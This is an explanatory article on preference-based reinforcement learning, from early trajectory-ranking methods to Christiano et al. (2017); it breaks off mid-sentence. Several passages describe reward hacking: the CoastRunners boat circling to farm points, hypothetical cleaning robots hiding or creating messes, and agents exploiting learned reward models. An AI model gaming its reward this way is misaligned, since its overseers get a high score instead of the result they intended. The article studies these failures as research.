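# Preference-based reinforcement learning from comparisons of trajectory segments: from the first methods to Christiano et al. (2017)

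## Why it is hard to tell a learning agent what is wanted

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer has to express the goal as a number that a machine can compute at every moment, which can be difficult. Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer program or a robot without requiring anyone to write the goal as a formula. A person says which of two pieces of the system's behaviour is better. From many such judgements, the system estimates what it should aim for and trains on that estimate. The early work, from around 2011, dealt with small control problems; by 2017 researchers had applied the method to video games and to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom.

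### Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error. The learner is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. At each step t, the agent receives an observation, which is whatever its sensors record, and responds with an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from an observation. In the standard setting, the environment also returns a reward, which is a single number, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward.

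A reward gives an agent little guidance because it applies only to the action the agent took. To find out whether another action would earn more, the agent has to try it, and some of the actions it tries will be bad. In supervised learning, by contrast, every training example includes the right answer.

A robot arm might hold a sponge over a table with three crumbs on it. Its observations are images from an overhead camera, and its actions are small movements of the arm. The designer might set the reward for each step to the number of crumbs that disappear from the image during that step. If one crumb disappears at each of the second, third and sixth steps of a six-step run, the rewards are 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. The full record of observations and actions from a run is a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards, here 3, is its return.

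Researchers often discount later rewards. They pick a number γ between 0 and 1 and multiply the reward that arrives t steps after the first by γ to the power t:

return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9 the run above is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.59 = 2.30. Discounting makes an early crumb worth more than a late one, and it keeps the sum finite for tasks that have no natural end. With γ near 0 only the next reward counts for much; with γ near 1 distant rewards weigh almost as heavily as immediate ones. Since chance usually plays a part in what happens, training aims at an average. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, an early paper on learning from rankings, write the return of a policy π as

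J(π) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ],

where E stands for the average over the trajectories that π produces and s is the state, meaning the whole situation and not only the part of it that the sensors capture.

The designer's purpose reaches the agent almost entirely through the reward function, the rule that assigns a number to each step. DeepMind (2021) described a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must turn it into a learning signal for an agent, Bob. Textbooks cover many algorithms that Bob can use to learn from the signal, but preference-based methods arose from Alice's difficulty in producing it.

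### A reward has to come from what the sensors record

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that the big successes of reinforcement learning came in domains with a well-specified reward. A board game has a winner, and a video game has a score. The paper's examples of tasks without such a reward are cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Nearly everyone can tell a scrambled egg from a ruined one, but the reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and it is far from obvious how to compute "scrambled" from camera pixels and joint angles. The function also has to run unattended, because the systems the paper considers need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

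So the designer rewards something measurable that usually goes along with the goal, such as crumbs vanishing from an image. In a second run on the same table, the arm drags a napkin over all three crumbs at the second step. The rewards are 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 and the discounted return is 2.7, compared with 2.30 for actually wiping the crumbs away. This reward therefore favours hiding the crumbs, and a stronger learning algorithm would only learn to hide them sooner.

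In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a survey of how machine learning systems cause accidents, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrate cases of this kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If it earns reward for seeing no messes, it can switch off its vision or cover the mess with something opaque. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make new ones. One cause they name is that the goal concerns the state of the world, which the robot observes only imperfectly. In theory, they add, there is always some reward function of actions and observations alone that is equivalent to the true objective. But such a function often depends on long stretches of the past, which they think makes it prohibitively hard to use in practice. For crumbs on a table, it would have to track where the crumbs lay and everything that has since moved on top of them. They are therefore claiming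 that a correct reward function may well exist but nobody is in a position to write it, which is more believable than the claim that none exists.

### The boat race

The napkin example is invented, but there is a well-documented real case. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), a post from OpenAI, the AI laboratory where both then worked. It involves CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that most players think is about finishing fast and ahead of the others. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for testing learning systems on racing games.

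The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon instead of finishing the race. It turned in a wide circle there, timing its movement to knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone can by completing the course normally.

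Circling scored higher than racing on the only measure in the system, so more training would have made the boat circle more reliably. More training would have been the remedy if the boat had circled because it had not yet learned to race. DeepMind (2020) classifies the case as reward shaping, the practice of giving small rewards on the way to a goal so that learning goes faster. Shaping is known to be safe if it is "potential-based", meaning that each step's bonus is the value assigned to the situation after the step minus the value assigned to the situation before it. Such bonuses cancel around a closed loop (exactly so if there is no discounting), so a boat that returns to its starting point gains nothing from them. The targets in the lagoon, however, gave new points on every lap. The label "reward shaping" may not quite fit, since by OpenAI's account the targets were the source of the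 score itself and not an aid added to a reward for finishing.

Clark and Amodei attribute the CoastRunners failure to a general habit of using "imperfect but easily measured proxies", because it is often infeasible to capture exactly what an agent should do. These proxies often work well. In CoastRunners, OpenAI could quite possibly have fixed the problem by reading the game's rules more carefully and adding a bonus for crossing the finish line.

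Amodei and colleagues had addressed this reply six months earlier by listing causes of reward exploitation that recur whoever the designer is. Reward exploitation, which they call reward hacking, is behaviour that scores highly on the reward but is not what the person wanted. One cause is imperfect observation. Another is Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An office robot's use of bleach may track how much it cleans, but if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it can earn the same reward by pouring the bleach down the drain. They granted that each instance can look like one designer's mistake and that people can usually correct the fault easily during the development of simple systems, but they expected such faults to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. In 2016 this forecast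 had rather little experimental work behind it, and they described the state of the field as predominantly theoretical.

A reward can also fail because it leaves something out. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way, because doing so does not lower its reward. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but it is much less clear how to add one for everything else in the room that the robot might damage.

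Of the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the closest to preference-based learning is what Amodei and colleagues call scalable oversight. Sometimes a person could judge the outcome well, but not often enough. For the office robot, the designer would ideally measure how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can do that for every training run, so designers rely on easier measures, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. The paper describes a setup in which the agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of steps or runs. One approach is to train a model to predict the reward for the rest, and in an active version the agent can request the reward where it would be most useful for learning. This is very nearly an outline of the method that Christiano and colleagues published a year later, which is no coincidence, since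 Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both papers. The earlier paper also notes that a reward function learned this way can have absurdly high values in places, which an agent can exploit as it could with any other reward function.

### What each way of conveying a goal demands of the person

If writing the reward is the hard part, the person can try to convey the goal in some other form. Michèle Sebag, one of the authors of *APRIL*, sorted the options in a set of lecture slides by what each of them needs. In Sebag (2013), in *Robotic modelling of the teacher’s values and mistakes*, standard reinforcement learning needs a reward function, inverse reinforcement learning needs an expert who demonstrates optimal behaviour, and preference-based reinforcement learning needs a knowledgeable teacher. The demands shrink along the way. (The list is not exhaustive. Clark and Amodei also suggest inferring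 a "common sense" reward for one game from the rewards of many similar games, and they see the weakness of the idea too: an agent that has learned from racing games that leaving the road costs little may carry that lesson to a place where it costs a great deal.)

Writing a reward is hard because the designer has to know the task, know what the sensors can and cannot detect, and foresee how a powerful optimiser will exploit any gap between the task and what the sensors detect. In the boat race, the designers did not foresee what the optimiser would do, and people tend to discover such behaviour only after it has happened.

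Teaching by demonstration requires skill at the task rather than foresight. The person does the task and the machine learns from the recording. The most direct version, behavioural cloning, trains a classifier on the recording to predict which action the expert took in each situation. Sebag lists two objections to it. The first is that classification theory assumes independent examples, and successive moments of one run are not independent. The second is that a single error might be fatal, presumably because it can carry the robot into situations the recording never covers.

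Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer the purpose behind a demonstration rather than copy its movements. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and continuing from there. If the expert acted optimally, the expert's action in each recorded state must have had a Q at least as high as that of any alternative. Each recorded choice therefore constrains the unknown reward, and the algorithm searches for a reward that satisfies all the constraints. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on that reward.

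Many different rewards can satisfy the constraints. A reward of zero everywhere does, since it makes every behaviour optimal. A recording of someone wiping a table from left to right fits both a reward for a clean table and a reward for moving sponges to the right. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy and treat it as a key issue. They use a heuristic to choose, among the rewards that fit, the one that separates the expert's policy most sharply from other, worse policies. Later versions that Sebag summarises require the expert's action to beat every alternative by a margin of at least 1, which rules out the zero reward. They also assume that somebody has already described the situation with informative features, such as the agent's speed or whether it has bumped into a pedestrian, so the algorithm only has to find the weights of those features.

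The assumption that the expert is optimal can be relaxed. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) instead assumes a demonstrator who chooses better actions more often, but not always the best one. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(η Q(s, a)), and the method estimates both the reward and η, which governs how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. In the paper's experiments, the method accurately recovered the preferences of a sub-optimal demonstrator and produced policies that served those preferences better than the demonstrator's own behaviour.

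Demonstrations would probably have been enough for the boat race. Clark and Amodei note that the vast majority of people would try to complete the course, so an agent that imitated them would do so too. But no refinement of the statistics can make up for a missing demonstration. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many degrees of freedom and a body very unlike a human one, where a person cannot act out what it should do. Akrour and colleagues came to the problem from swarm robotics, where the designer sets a goal for the whole swarm and so cannot say what any single robot should be rewarded for, let alone demonstrate its behavior.

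### Recognising what one cannot specify or perform

Another option is to let the machine act and have a person judge what it does. Akrour and colleagues consider an expert who can neither design a reward nor demonstrate the behaviour, but can still rank what the robot does. Sebag's slides reduce the requirement further, to knowing whether there has been progress. All preference-based methods assume that people can recognise good behaviour that they could neither define nor carry out, just as many people who cannot dive can tell a good dive from a bad one.

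The main advantage of judging behavior over writing a reward is that a person can respond to a problem when it appears instead of having to foresee it. The designer of a safe reward for the table has to think of the napkin in advance, while a judge only has to notice it sliding across the crumbs and prefer the other run. Clark and Amodei made the same point about their boat, guessing that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have stopped the circling, though they did not report trying it. Judging helps only if the person can see the trick, however, and Sebag spent much of her talk on teachers' mistakes, which are especially likely when two demonstrations are close in quality or equally bad.

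Judging also takes a lot of human time. A demonstration shows a complete solution, while the answer to "which of these two is better?" carries at most one bit of information. In principle a person could act as the reward function and grade everything the agent does, but a single training run with a thousand hours of experience would then require a thousand hours of watching. Christiano and colleagues consider this impractical and say the amount of human feedback must fall by several orders of magnitude. They instead use human judgements to fit a reward model, a learned estimate of the reward function, which then grades the rest of the agent's behaviour.

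"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017) sets four requirements for a solution. It should handle tasks where the person can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. Non-expert users should be able to teach the agent, which rules out methods that require the teacher to understand the algorithm or supply hand-made features. The solution should also scale to large problems and need little feedback from the user. These last two requirements conflict, because larger problems need more experience but the person's patience does not grow, so the share of behaviour the person sees has to keep falling.

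The formal setting in the 2017 paper follows from these demands. The agent still receives observations and takes actions, but the environment gives it no reward. Instead, a human overseer can express a preference between two segments, which are short stretches of a trajectory. The agent must produce trajectories that the overseer prefers while asking for as few comparisons as possible.

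## Feedback as scores and as ranked actions

One forerunner of the 2017 method, *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, 2011), used no comparisons. A person trained a simulated artificial arm with two keys, one giving a reward of +0.5 and the other −0.5, and these key presses were the only reward the arm's controller received. Other researchers asked people to rate a whole run with a number, or had a program rank the actions open to the agent. These alternatives show fairly clearly the advantages and disadvantages of comparing two runs.

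### Training an artificial arm with two keys

A myoelectric prosthesis is a powered artificial limb controlled by electrical signals from the wearer's muscles. Setting one up usually takes a clinician and repeated recalibration. A wearer may have a clear goal (the paper's example is "zip up my new backpack") but no way to express it as control parameters. Pilarski and colleagues wanted to let the wearer train the limb by approving or disapproving of what it did.

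Every 5 milliseconds, the learner took in four numbers and output two, the speeds at which to turn the wrist and the elbow. The inputs were the angles of the two joints, the activity of the biceps minus that of the triceps, and the same difference for the muscles that bend and straighten the wrist. The system laid 100 overlapping grids over the space of possible inputs and recorded which cell of each grid the current input fell into. This produced about 4.6 million yes-or-no features, of which exactly 101 were on at any moment (one per grid and one that was always on). The learner could therefore compute each value it needed by adding up 101 weights, which is fast enough to do every 5 milliseconds.

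The learning algorithm was an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy. For each joint, it computes a mean speed μ and a spread σ, and draws the actual speed at random from the normal distribution with that mean and spread. The critic is an estimate, V(s), of the discounted return to expect from state s if the actor carries on as it is. After each step, the algorithm checks the estimate against what happened:

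δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, γ is 0.99 and δ is the temporal-difference error. Suppose the critic's estimate for s was 2.0, a key press then brings +0.5, and the estimate for s′ is 1.9. Then δ = 0.5 + 1.88 − 2.0 = 0.38, so the step went better than expected. The algorithm raises the critic's estimate for s and moves the actor's mean towards the speed it just tried. A negative δ moves the mean away from that speed. The spread σ shrinks when speeds close to the mean turn out well and grows when speeds far from it do.

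A reward may be due to an action taken some steps earlier, so the algorithm keeps an eligibility trace, a record of recently active features in which every entry is multiplied by a constant factor at each step. It applies δ to each entry in proportion to the entry's current size. The factor here was 0.3, so the previous step counts for 30 percent as much as the current one and the step before that for 9 percent. The trace therefore covers perhaps the last 20 milliseconds, which is less time than a person needs to see a movement and press a key.

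Pilarski and colleagues therefore put a second trace on the reward. After a key press, each step's reward was a fixed fraction of the previous one, plus any new press, until the total dropped below a small threshold. They say that this trace connects human responses, which take seconds, to updates that happen every few milliseconds, and that without it δ stayed high and the policy never became accurate. But they give the fraction as 0.01, which would reduce a press of 0.5 to 0.005 one step later, so it is hard to see how the trace alone could span seconds. The critic may also have helped, because its estimates rise in states that tend to come before approval.

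The muscle signals came from one able-bodied subject, who reached out, relaxed or pulled back an arm on a cue every ten seconds. The team made one recording of about five minutes for training and another, on a different day, for testing. During training they replayed the first recording repeatedly while a person watched the simulated arm, with the target posture drawn over it, and pressed a key whenever they wished. To make the task easier, the learner was first trained on each joint separately, for 100,000 steps each, then on both together. A run lasted 300,000 steps and took less than 10 minutes of user interaction. After training, the arm followed the target angles for most of the test recording.

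The team also trained the arm with a fixed reward of +1 when both joints were within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the target and −0.5 otherwise. The arm again stayed on target for most of the test. These runs lasted 750,000 steps, and the runs with a human trainer were 40 percent as long, but this doesn't show that the arm learned faster from a person. Both lengths were fixed, and the paper plots joint angles without reporting how many steps each method needed to reach the same level of error. The comparison does show that occasional key presses could replace a formula on this task. But the trainer was looking at a target that the program already had, so the experiment did not test whether a person could convey a goal that nobody had written down.

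Some of the learned postures were consistently a little too high or too low. Pilarski and colleagues attributed this mainly to the trainer's judgement of what was close enough. This dependence on the trainer may be an advantage when a wearer is adjusting a limb to taste.

They also warned about inconsistent feedback. If the trainer stops rewarding a behaviour or starts rewarding it very differently, δ grows, σ grows with it, and the arm begins to try other movements. This is useful when the wearer's wishes have changed, but it can spoil a good policy when the trainer is merely tired or erratic. One remedy is to stop learning once training is over. Pilarski and colleagues thought it would be much better to find a way to keep the reward consistent while the person is giving little feedback, but they left that problem open.

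### What does a key press mean?

Two years earlier, Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a system that could keep working without its trainer. TAMER fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the signal the person would give for action a in state s, and takes the action with the highest prediction. When the trainer gives a signal h, TAMER adjusts the function to reduce the error h − Ĥ(s, a). When the trainer gives no signal, TAMER leaves the function unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away or left because they were satisfied with its behavior.

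Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up future rewards, TAMER does not add up future signals. Knox and Stone argue that a person watching has already thought about where an action leads, so their feedback on the action takes its consequences into account. If so, the hard problem of tracing a late reward back to its cause reduces to allowing for the person's reaction time. For fast tasks, TAMER spreads each signal over the steps in a short window before it, weighting each step by the probability that the person was responding to it. In their test on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the window ran from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the key press.

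Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. By the third game, their agents were clearing about 66 lines per game, whereas a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in Knox and Stone's own tests reached about 30 after hundreds of games. Methods that search directly over policies eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games. On Mountain Car, with 19 trainers, TAMER had the better average total over 20 attempts. A well-tuned standard algorithm caught up after about five attempts, and the agents of the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than that algorithm. Human feedback thus brought quick early progress, and the quality of the result depended on the trainer.

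Knox and Stone suspected, but had not tested, that a trainer's standards rise as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. Some workers saw a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green, some an "alright" dog that took an unnecessarily long detour, and some a "good" dog that took the shortest safe path. After two rounds, every dog took the detour. The workers rated each step from −50 to +50, and all of them saw the same first step in the last round. On average, people who had been watching a bad dog rated that step +9.8, those with an alright dog −18.3 and those with a good one −10.8.

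So the same action in the same state drew praise or blame depending on what the dog had been doing before. MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which is the expected gain from taking action a first rather than following the current policy throughout. If the shortest path is worth 10, the detour 6 and the walk through the green 1, then the detour has an advantage of +5 for a dog that always walks through the green, 0 for a dog that always takes the detour and −4 for a dog that always takes the shortest path. The experiment fits this only in part. By the formula, the workers with the alright dog should have been roughly neutral, and they were on average the harshest group, although the difference between them and the workers with the good dog was not statistically reliable. The result is good evidence that feedback depends on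 the current policy. It is weaker evidence that the advantage function describes how.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has an actor but no critic. In an ordinary actor-critic method, δ is an estimate of the advantage, and COACH replaces it with the person's number. In Pilarski and colleagues' system, a press of +0.5 can still count against a movement if the critic's estimate was high enough beforehand. Something similar can happen in TAMER, as MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated with a small wheeled robot. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, and then for driving forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, and they rewarded it once more. The robot then drove off, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier burst and lowered the predicted signal for staying below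 that for driving forward. In COACH, even a small reward for staying would strengthen that behavior.

COACH learned five behaviours on the same robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. However, a co-author did the training, and the comparison was qualitative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learning behaviours from raw pixels in Minecraft.

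MacGlashan and colleagues also explain why it is risky to treat approval as a reward to collect, as Pilarski and colleagues did. Earlier studies had found that this often leads to "positive reward cycles", in which the agent repeats a loop of behaviour that earns praise, much as the boat in CoastRunners circled its lagoon. The dog result from MacGlashan and colleagues also shows a difficulty with fitting a reward model to scores. If the detour earns praise early in training and blame later, scores from the two periods contradict each other, and a model fitted to all of them will learn some average of the two.

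### Rating a whole run

A person can also give the agent's whole run a numerical rating after it finishes. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) used such ratings to teach a robot hand to grasp. They accepted that people are better at relative judgements than at absolute ones, but objected that a ranking of two runs conveys a single bit. They cite a review by the psychologist George Miller, which found that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when they judge something that varies along one dimension. Miller's figures concern how many different stimuli people can tell apart, so they are an indirect guide to how much information a rating gives about a grasp. A rating can also show that one grasp is much better than another, which a ranking cannot.

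Because ratings are noisy, Daniel and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to them, a statistical model that returns both a predicted rating and a measure of its own uncertainty. The input to this model is a short list of features that summarise the run, which the designer has to choose. The robot makes a batch of attempts, the model supplies a reward for each, and a standard algorithm improves the policy. The system then picks out the attempt that looks most likely to beat the best so far. If the person has already rated it, the system asks nothing. Otherwise, it asks for a rating only if the model's uncertainty is large compared with the usual noise in the person's ratings. (Christiano and colleagues later chose their questions by a different rule, based on disagreement within a group of models.)

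The robot had to pick up a small 350-gram cardboard box without a camera. The features were the forces at its fingertips, and a person rated grasps between −1000 and +1000. In each of three trials, the robot made 150 attempts and learned to grasp the box. The system requested 6 ratings in the first trial and 12 in the second. In the third, a thumb joint failed partway through, and the system requested more ratings as it searched for a new grasp, for a total of 27. With a simple hand-written reward based on the same forces, the robot learned to lift the box but not to keep it upright, whereas the person could see whether the box had tilted and lower the rating. Using the reward model from the first trial, the robot also learned to pick up a wooden pestle without any new ratings.

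El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from runs that already exist, such as the logs of a system in use. An expert scores each run afterwards, and the method looks for a reward for each step that adds up to the scores. It describes every state by a list of features φ(s) and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·φ(s). The score of a run should then be close to

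θ · [ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ],

and ordinary least-squares regression finds the weights θ that fit best. Take the robot arm with its three crumbs, and leave out discounting. One run wipes up all three crumbs and scores 9, another hides all three under the napkin and scores 0, and a third wipes up two, hides one and scores 6. If the features count the crumbs wiped up and the crumbs hidden at each step, the regression gives 3 for a crumb wiped up and 0 for a crumb hidden. From three verdicts on whole runs it has recovered a reward for single steps, but only because someone thought to include hidden crumbs among the features.

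El Asri and colleagues prove that if the expert's scores are sums of this kind plus random noise that averages out to zero, the expected squared error of the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of features divided by the number of scored runs. They also compared their method with inverse reinforcement learning on small random problems, using a program to supply noisy scores. With 300 runs, one older algorithm needed demonstrations that were optimal in about 60 percent of states to match the scores, and another needed 40 percent. With 500 runs, the figures rose to 80 and 55 percent, so scores are most useful when the available behaviour is poor.

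El Asri and colleagues tested their method on a telephone-style system for booking appointments by voice. Real users had rated 1,734 dialogues from 1 to 10. El Asri and colleagues fitted a model to predict these ratings from features such as the number of turns and whether the booking succeeded, then used it to score simulated dialogues. The policy they learned from 1,500 simulated dialogues had a predicted rating of 8.45, compared with 8.27 for a hand-written policy. Its dialogues were almost two turns shorter, but its task completion score was 0.79, down from 0.88. The same model supplied both the training scores and the predicted ratings, so the gain shows that the method successfully optimised that model. No callers tried the new policy, so the test doesn't show whether they would accept a worse appointment for a shorter conversation.

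In the same year, Burchfiel (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, similarly described the change as turning the expert from a demonstrator into a judge. The paper includes a proof that finding a policy whose runs would be most informative to score is computationally intractable in general (strongly NP-hard), so a practical system has to use an approximate rule to choose which runs the expert scores.

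El Asri and colleagues see a further advantage of scores over comparisons, since a hundred scores imply an order for all 4,950 pairs of runs without anyone having to compare each pair. This holds only if the expert uses the scale the same way from the first run to the last. A gradual rise in the expert's standards would not average out like the noise in their proof.

### Ranking the actions in a state

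Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues observe in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2012) that in many real domains numerical feedback is hard to obtain, or people define it arbitrarily because conventional algorithms need it. A designer who subtracts 10 points when a boat collides may get a different policy from one who subtracts 1,000, and neither may have a particular reason for the number. Yet both would agree that a lap without a collision is better than the same lap with one.

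*Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) describes a method that ranks actions. The system tries each available action in a state, then follows the current policy to see how things turn out, a process called a rollout. For example, when a robot is wiping a table, if pressing the sponge down leads to a cleaner table than lifting it, and lifting it leads to a cleaner table than pushing it sideways, the three actions are ranked in that order for that state. From many such rankings, the system learns to predict the order of actions in states it has not tried, and the new policy takes whichever action ranks first. Each ranking assumes that the old policy takes over after the first action, so the system then repeats the procedure with the new policy.

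This method produces a better policy but no reward function. The rankings came from comparing simulated outcomes, not from a person. Cheng, Fürnkranz and their colleagues showed how to learn from rankings without magnitudes, but they did not test how well or how patiently a person would rank the actions. The procedure also has to return to the same state once for every action, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a physical robot.

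### What each form costs the person

Live scoring takes little of a person's time when the task is short. Knox and Stone told their Tetris trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and a session of about 15 minutes. But the person has to be present while the agent learns, and the agent can go no faster than the person can follow. Pilarski and colleagues needed up to 10 minutes of someone's attention for 300,000 steps, or 25 minutes of experience. At that rate, a thousand hours of experience would take up to 400 hours of attention. Fatigue and shifting standards, which already caused trouble in sessions of a few minutes, would presumably get worse.

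Ranking actions would take even more work if a person had to do it. With five actions to try in each of a thousand states, the person would have to watch 5,000 continuations before the policy first improved.

Rating whole runs takes much less of the person's effort because a model predicts the remaining ratings. In the second grasping trial, the person rated 12 of 150 attempts, and the robot could have kept practising against the learned reward without more ratings. But the person has to keep a consistent scale, remembering at the two-hundredth run what earned a 7 at the start. Someone who only says which of two runs is better doesn't need to remember this, but has to watch both runs to give one bit of information. Daniel and colleagues thought that was too little information for the effort, and it was 2017 before Christiano and colleagues tested scores against comparisons on the same tasks.

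## Ranking whole trajectories: Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag

If a comparison carries only one bit, a system that learns from comparisons must either ask a person for many of them or choose them well. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag worked on how to choose them in a series of papers from 2011 to 2014. The first, *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), set a budget of a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings for teaching a robot a behaviour.

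Akrour and colleagues were interested in swarms of small, cheap robots, so they wanted a method that did not need a simulator. The computation needed to simulate a swarm grows faster than the number of robots, and manufacturing differences between the robots make a simulation a poor guide to how the real ones will behave. Without a simulator, the method could not use informative features such as a robot's distance from obstacles or from other robots. It had to rely on the log of the robot's own sensors and motors.

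### From a ranking to the next attempt

In each round of training, the robot runs a policy for a fixed number of steps, and the expert watches and ranks the run against earlier ones. The system then refits a utility function, which scores whole trajectories, so that the scores agree with the rankings as far as possible. Finally, the robot tries out many new policies on its own, and the system uses their scores to pick one to show the expert next.

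In the 2011 version, the expert ranks each new run among all the runs so far. From 2012 on, the expert only says whether the new run beats the best one so far. The two kinds of "ranking" therefore take different amounts of work. Placing a run among 38 others takes five or six pairwise comparisons even if the expert works efficiently, while comparing it with the best takes one and requires remembering only one earlier run.

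The loop needs two runs to start. Randomly chosen policies tend to be dull and hard to rank, so the system searches a random set for the policy that passes through the most varied sensor readings, then picks the one that differs most from it. In the experiments, this selection made little difference after the first few rankings.

### Why the score applies to behaviour

Each policy in the 2011 robot experiments was a small neural network with 121 weights, which turned the readings of eight infrared sensors into commands for two motors. *APRIL* explains why learning a utility function directly on those weights works badly. The expert responds to the robot's behavior, which can change abruptly with the weights. A slight adjustment may make a robot that tended to veer left at an obstacle veer right instead, and so end up in another part of the arena. The expert may then have good reason to judge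 two nearly identical networks in opposite ways, so utility does not vary smoothly with the weights and is hard to learn from them.

The system instead describes a run by its log. At each step, the log holds one list of numbers, the current sensor readings and motor commands. The first list becomes the first "sensori-motor state". If a later list differs from every existing state by more than a threshold ε in at least one of its numbers, it becomes a new state. The description of a run is then the fraction of its steps that the robot spent in (that is, within ε of) each state:

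μᵢ = (number of steps in state i) / (total number of steps)

With ε at 0.45, the experiments produced fewer than 1,000 states. If a new state appears in a later run, the earlier runs get a 0 for it, so the old rankings stay usable.

These features are designed to require no knowledge of the task. However, the number of states grows exponentially as ε shrinks, which Akrour and colleagues call the main limitation of the approach. The fractions also discard the order of events, so a robot that finds its target and then wanders off can get the same description as one that wanders first and then finds it.

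The utility of a run is a weighted sum of the fractions:

J(μ) = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₙμₙ

Every step in state i therefore adds the same small amount to the score. The system learns this utility from judgments of whole runs, but the utility is equivalent to a reward for single steps, and the later papers use this equivalence.

### Fitting the weights to the rankings

To find the weights, the system solves a standard problem from the field of learning to rank:

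minimise ½‖w‖² + C · (sum of all ξᵢⱼ)

subject to J(μᵢ) − J(μⱼ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0, for every pair in which the expert ranked run i above run j.

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The constraint requires the better run to outscore the worse one by a margin of at least 1, which rules out the all-zero solution, as it does in inverse reinforcement learning. Keeping the weights small with the required margin fixed at 1 selects the direction of w that separates the ranked pairs most widely. The slack term ξᵢⱼ is the amount by which a pair falls short of the margin, and C is the penalty per unit of slack. Slack allows a solution even if the rankings contradict each other.

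Suppose there are only two states, "driving through open space" and "pushing against a wall". Run A spends 20 percent of its time in the open and 80 percent against the wall, so μ = (0.2, 0.8). Run B has μ = (0.6, 0.4), and the expert prefers B. The constraint is

0.4 w₁ − 0.4 w₂ ≥ 1 − ξ.

With C = 100, the value in *APRIL*, slack is penalized heavily and the solution is w = (1.25, −1.25) with ξ = 0. Run A scores −0.75 and run B scores 0.25, a difference of 1. With C = 1, the 2011 setting, the objective is lowest at w = (0.4, −0.4), with a slack of 0.68. Both settings rank run B above run A.

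The robot now demonstrates run D, with μ = (0.9, 0.1). The weights (1.25, −1.25) give it a score of 1.0, well above B. But D spent most of its time circling in the open, and the expert ranks it below B. No two weights can satisfy both rankings, since the first requires w₁ to be larger than w₂ and the second requires the opposite. With C = 100, the solution is still w = (1.25, −1.25), with a slack of 1.75 for the second ranking, so the utility function still favours circling. This happens because the features do not distinguish circling from going somewhere. A smaller ε might have split "open space" into driving straight and turning, and three weights could then have satisfied both rankings. With hundreds of states and a few dozen rankings, such outright contradictions are unlikely.

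A state's weight can rise early in training, when visiting that state distinguishes better runs from worse ones, and fall later, when every run passes through it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the estimated value of a state under the best known policy can only rise as the agent finds better policies.

### Finding a new policy

After each refit, the robot searches for a better policy by trial and error. It makes seven random variations of its current best network, runs each one to obtain its time fractions, keeps the best and repeats. In a maze experiment it did this ten times for each run shown to the expert, which meant 70 runs that the expert didn't have to watch. This saves the expert time, but 70 runs of 2,000 steps between questions would take a physical robot a long time.

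The utility function cannot guide this search alone. A state that no ranked run has visited has a weight of zero, so discovering it earns nothing. The system therefore adds a bonus for novelty:

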